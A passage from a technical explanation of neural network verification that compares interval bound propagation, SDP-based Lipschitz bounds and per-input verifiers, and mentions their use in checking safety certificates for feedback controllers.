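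Since y is never negative, z is always zero, and interval propagation proves this for all x at once. The product bound is 1,000,000, and no global method that uses only the fact that slopes lie in [0, 1] can give a smaller one. Choosing Q and R doesn't help either, because the looseness comes from the network's interior. Ignoring the biases can also provably inflate a bound by a factor proportional to the layer's width, and this can happen again at each layer.

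Interval bounds have the opposite weakness, because they don't account for how neurons' values vary together. For f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5 with x between −1 and 1, they show only that the output stays within 1.52 of f(0). An SDP can prove a Lipschitz bound of 1, which limits the difference to 1. The true maximum difference is 0.56. Stronger verifiers keep linear relations between neurons and split the input region until the bounds are tight enough, which can take exponential time.

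For a single input and a known perturbation set, a direct verifier is often the better choice. It can handle boxes and asymmetric sets without enclosing them in an ellipsoid. But it has to run again for every input, whereas a global weighted bound covers every pair of inputs. Feedback systems often need a global guarantee because the inputs a controller will meet aren't known in advance. Badings and colleagues use both approaches. They bound the certificate network's output directly over each grid cell to check the initial and unsafe states, and use Lipschitz constants to check how the certificate changes from one time step to the next.
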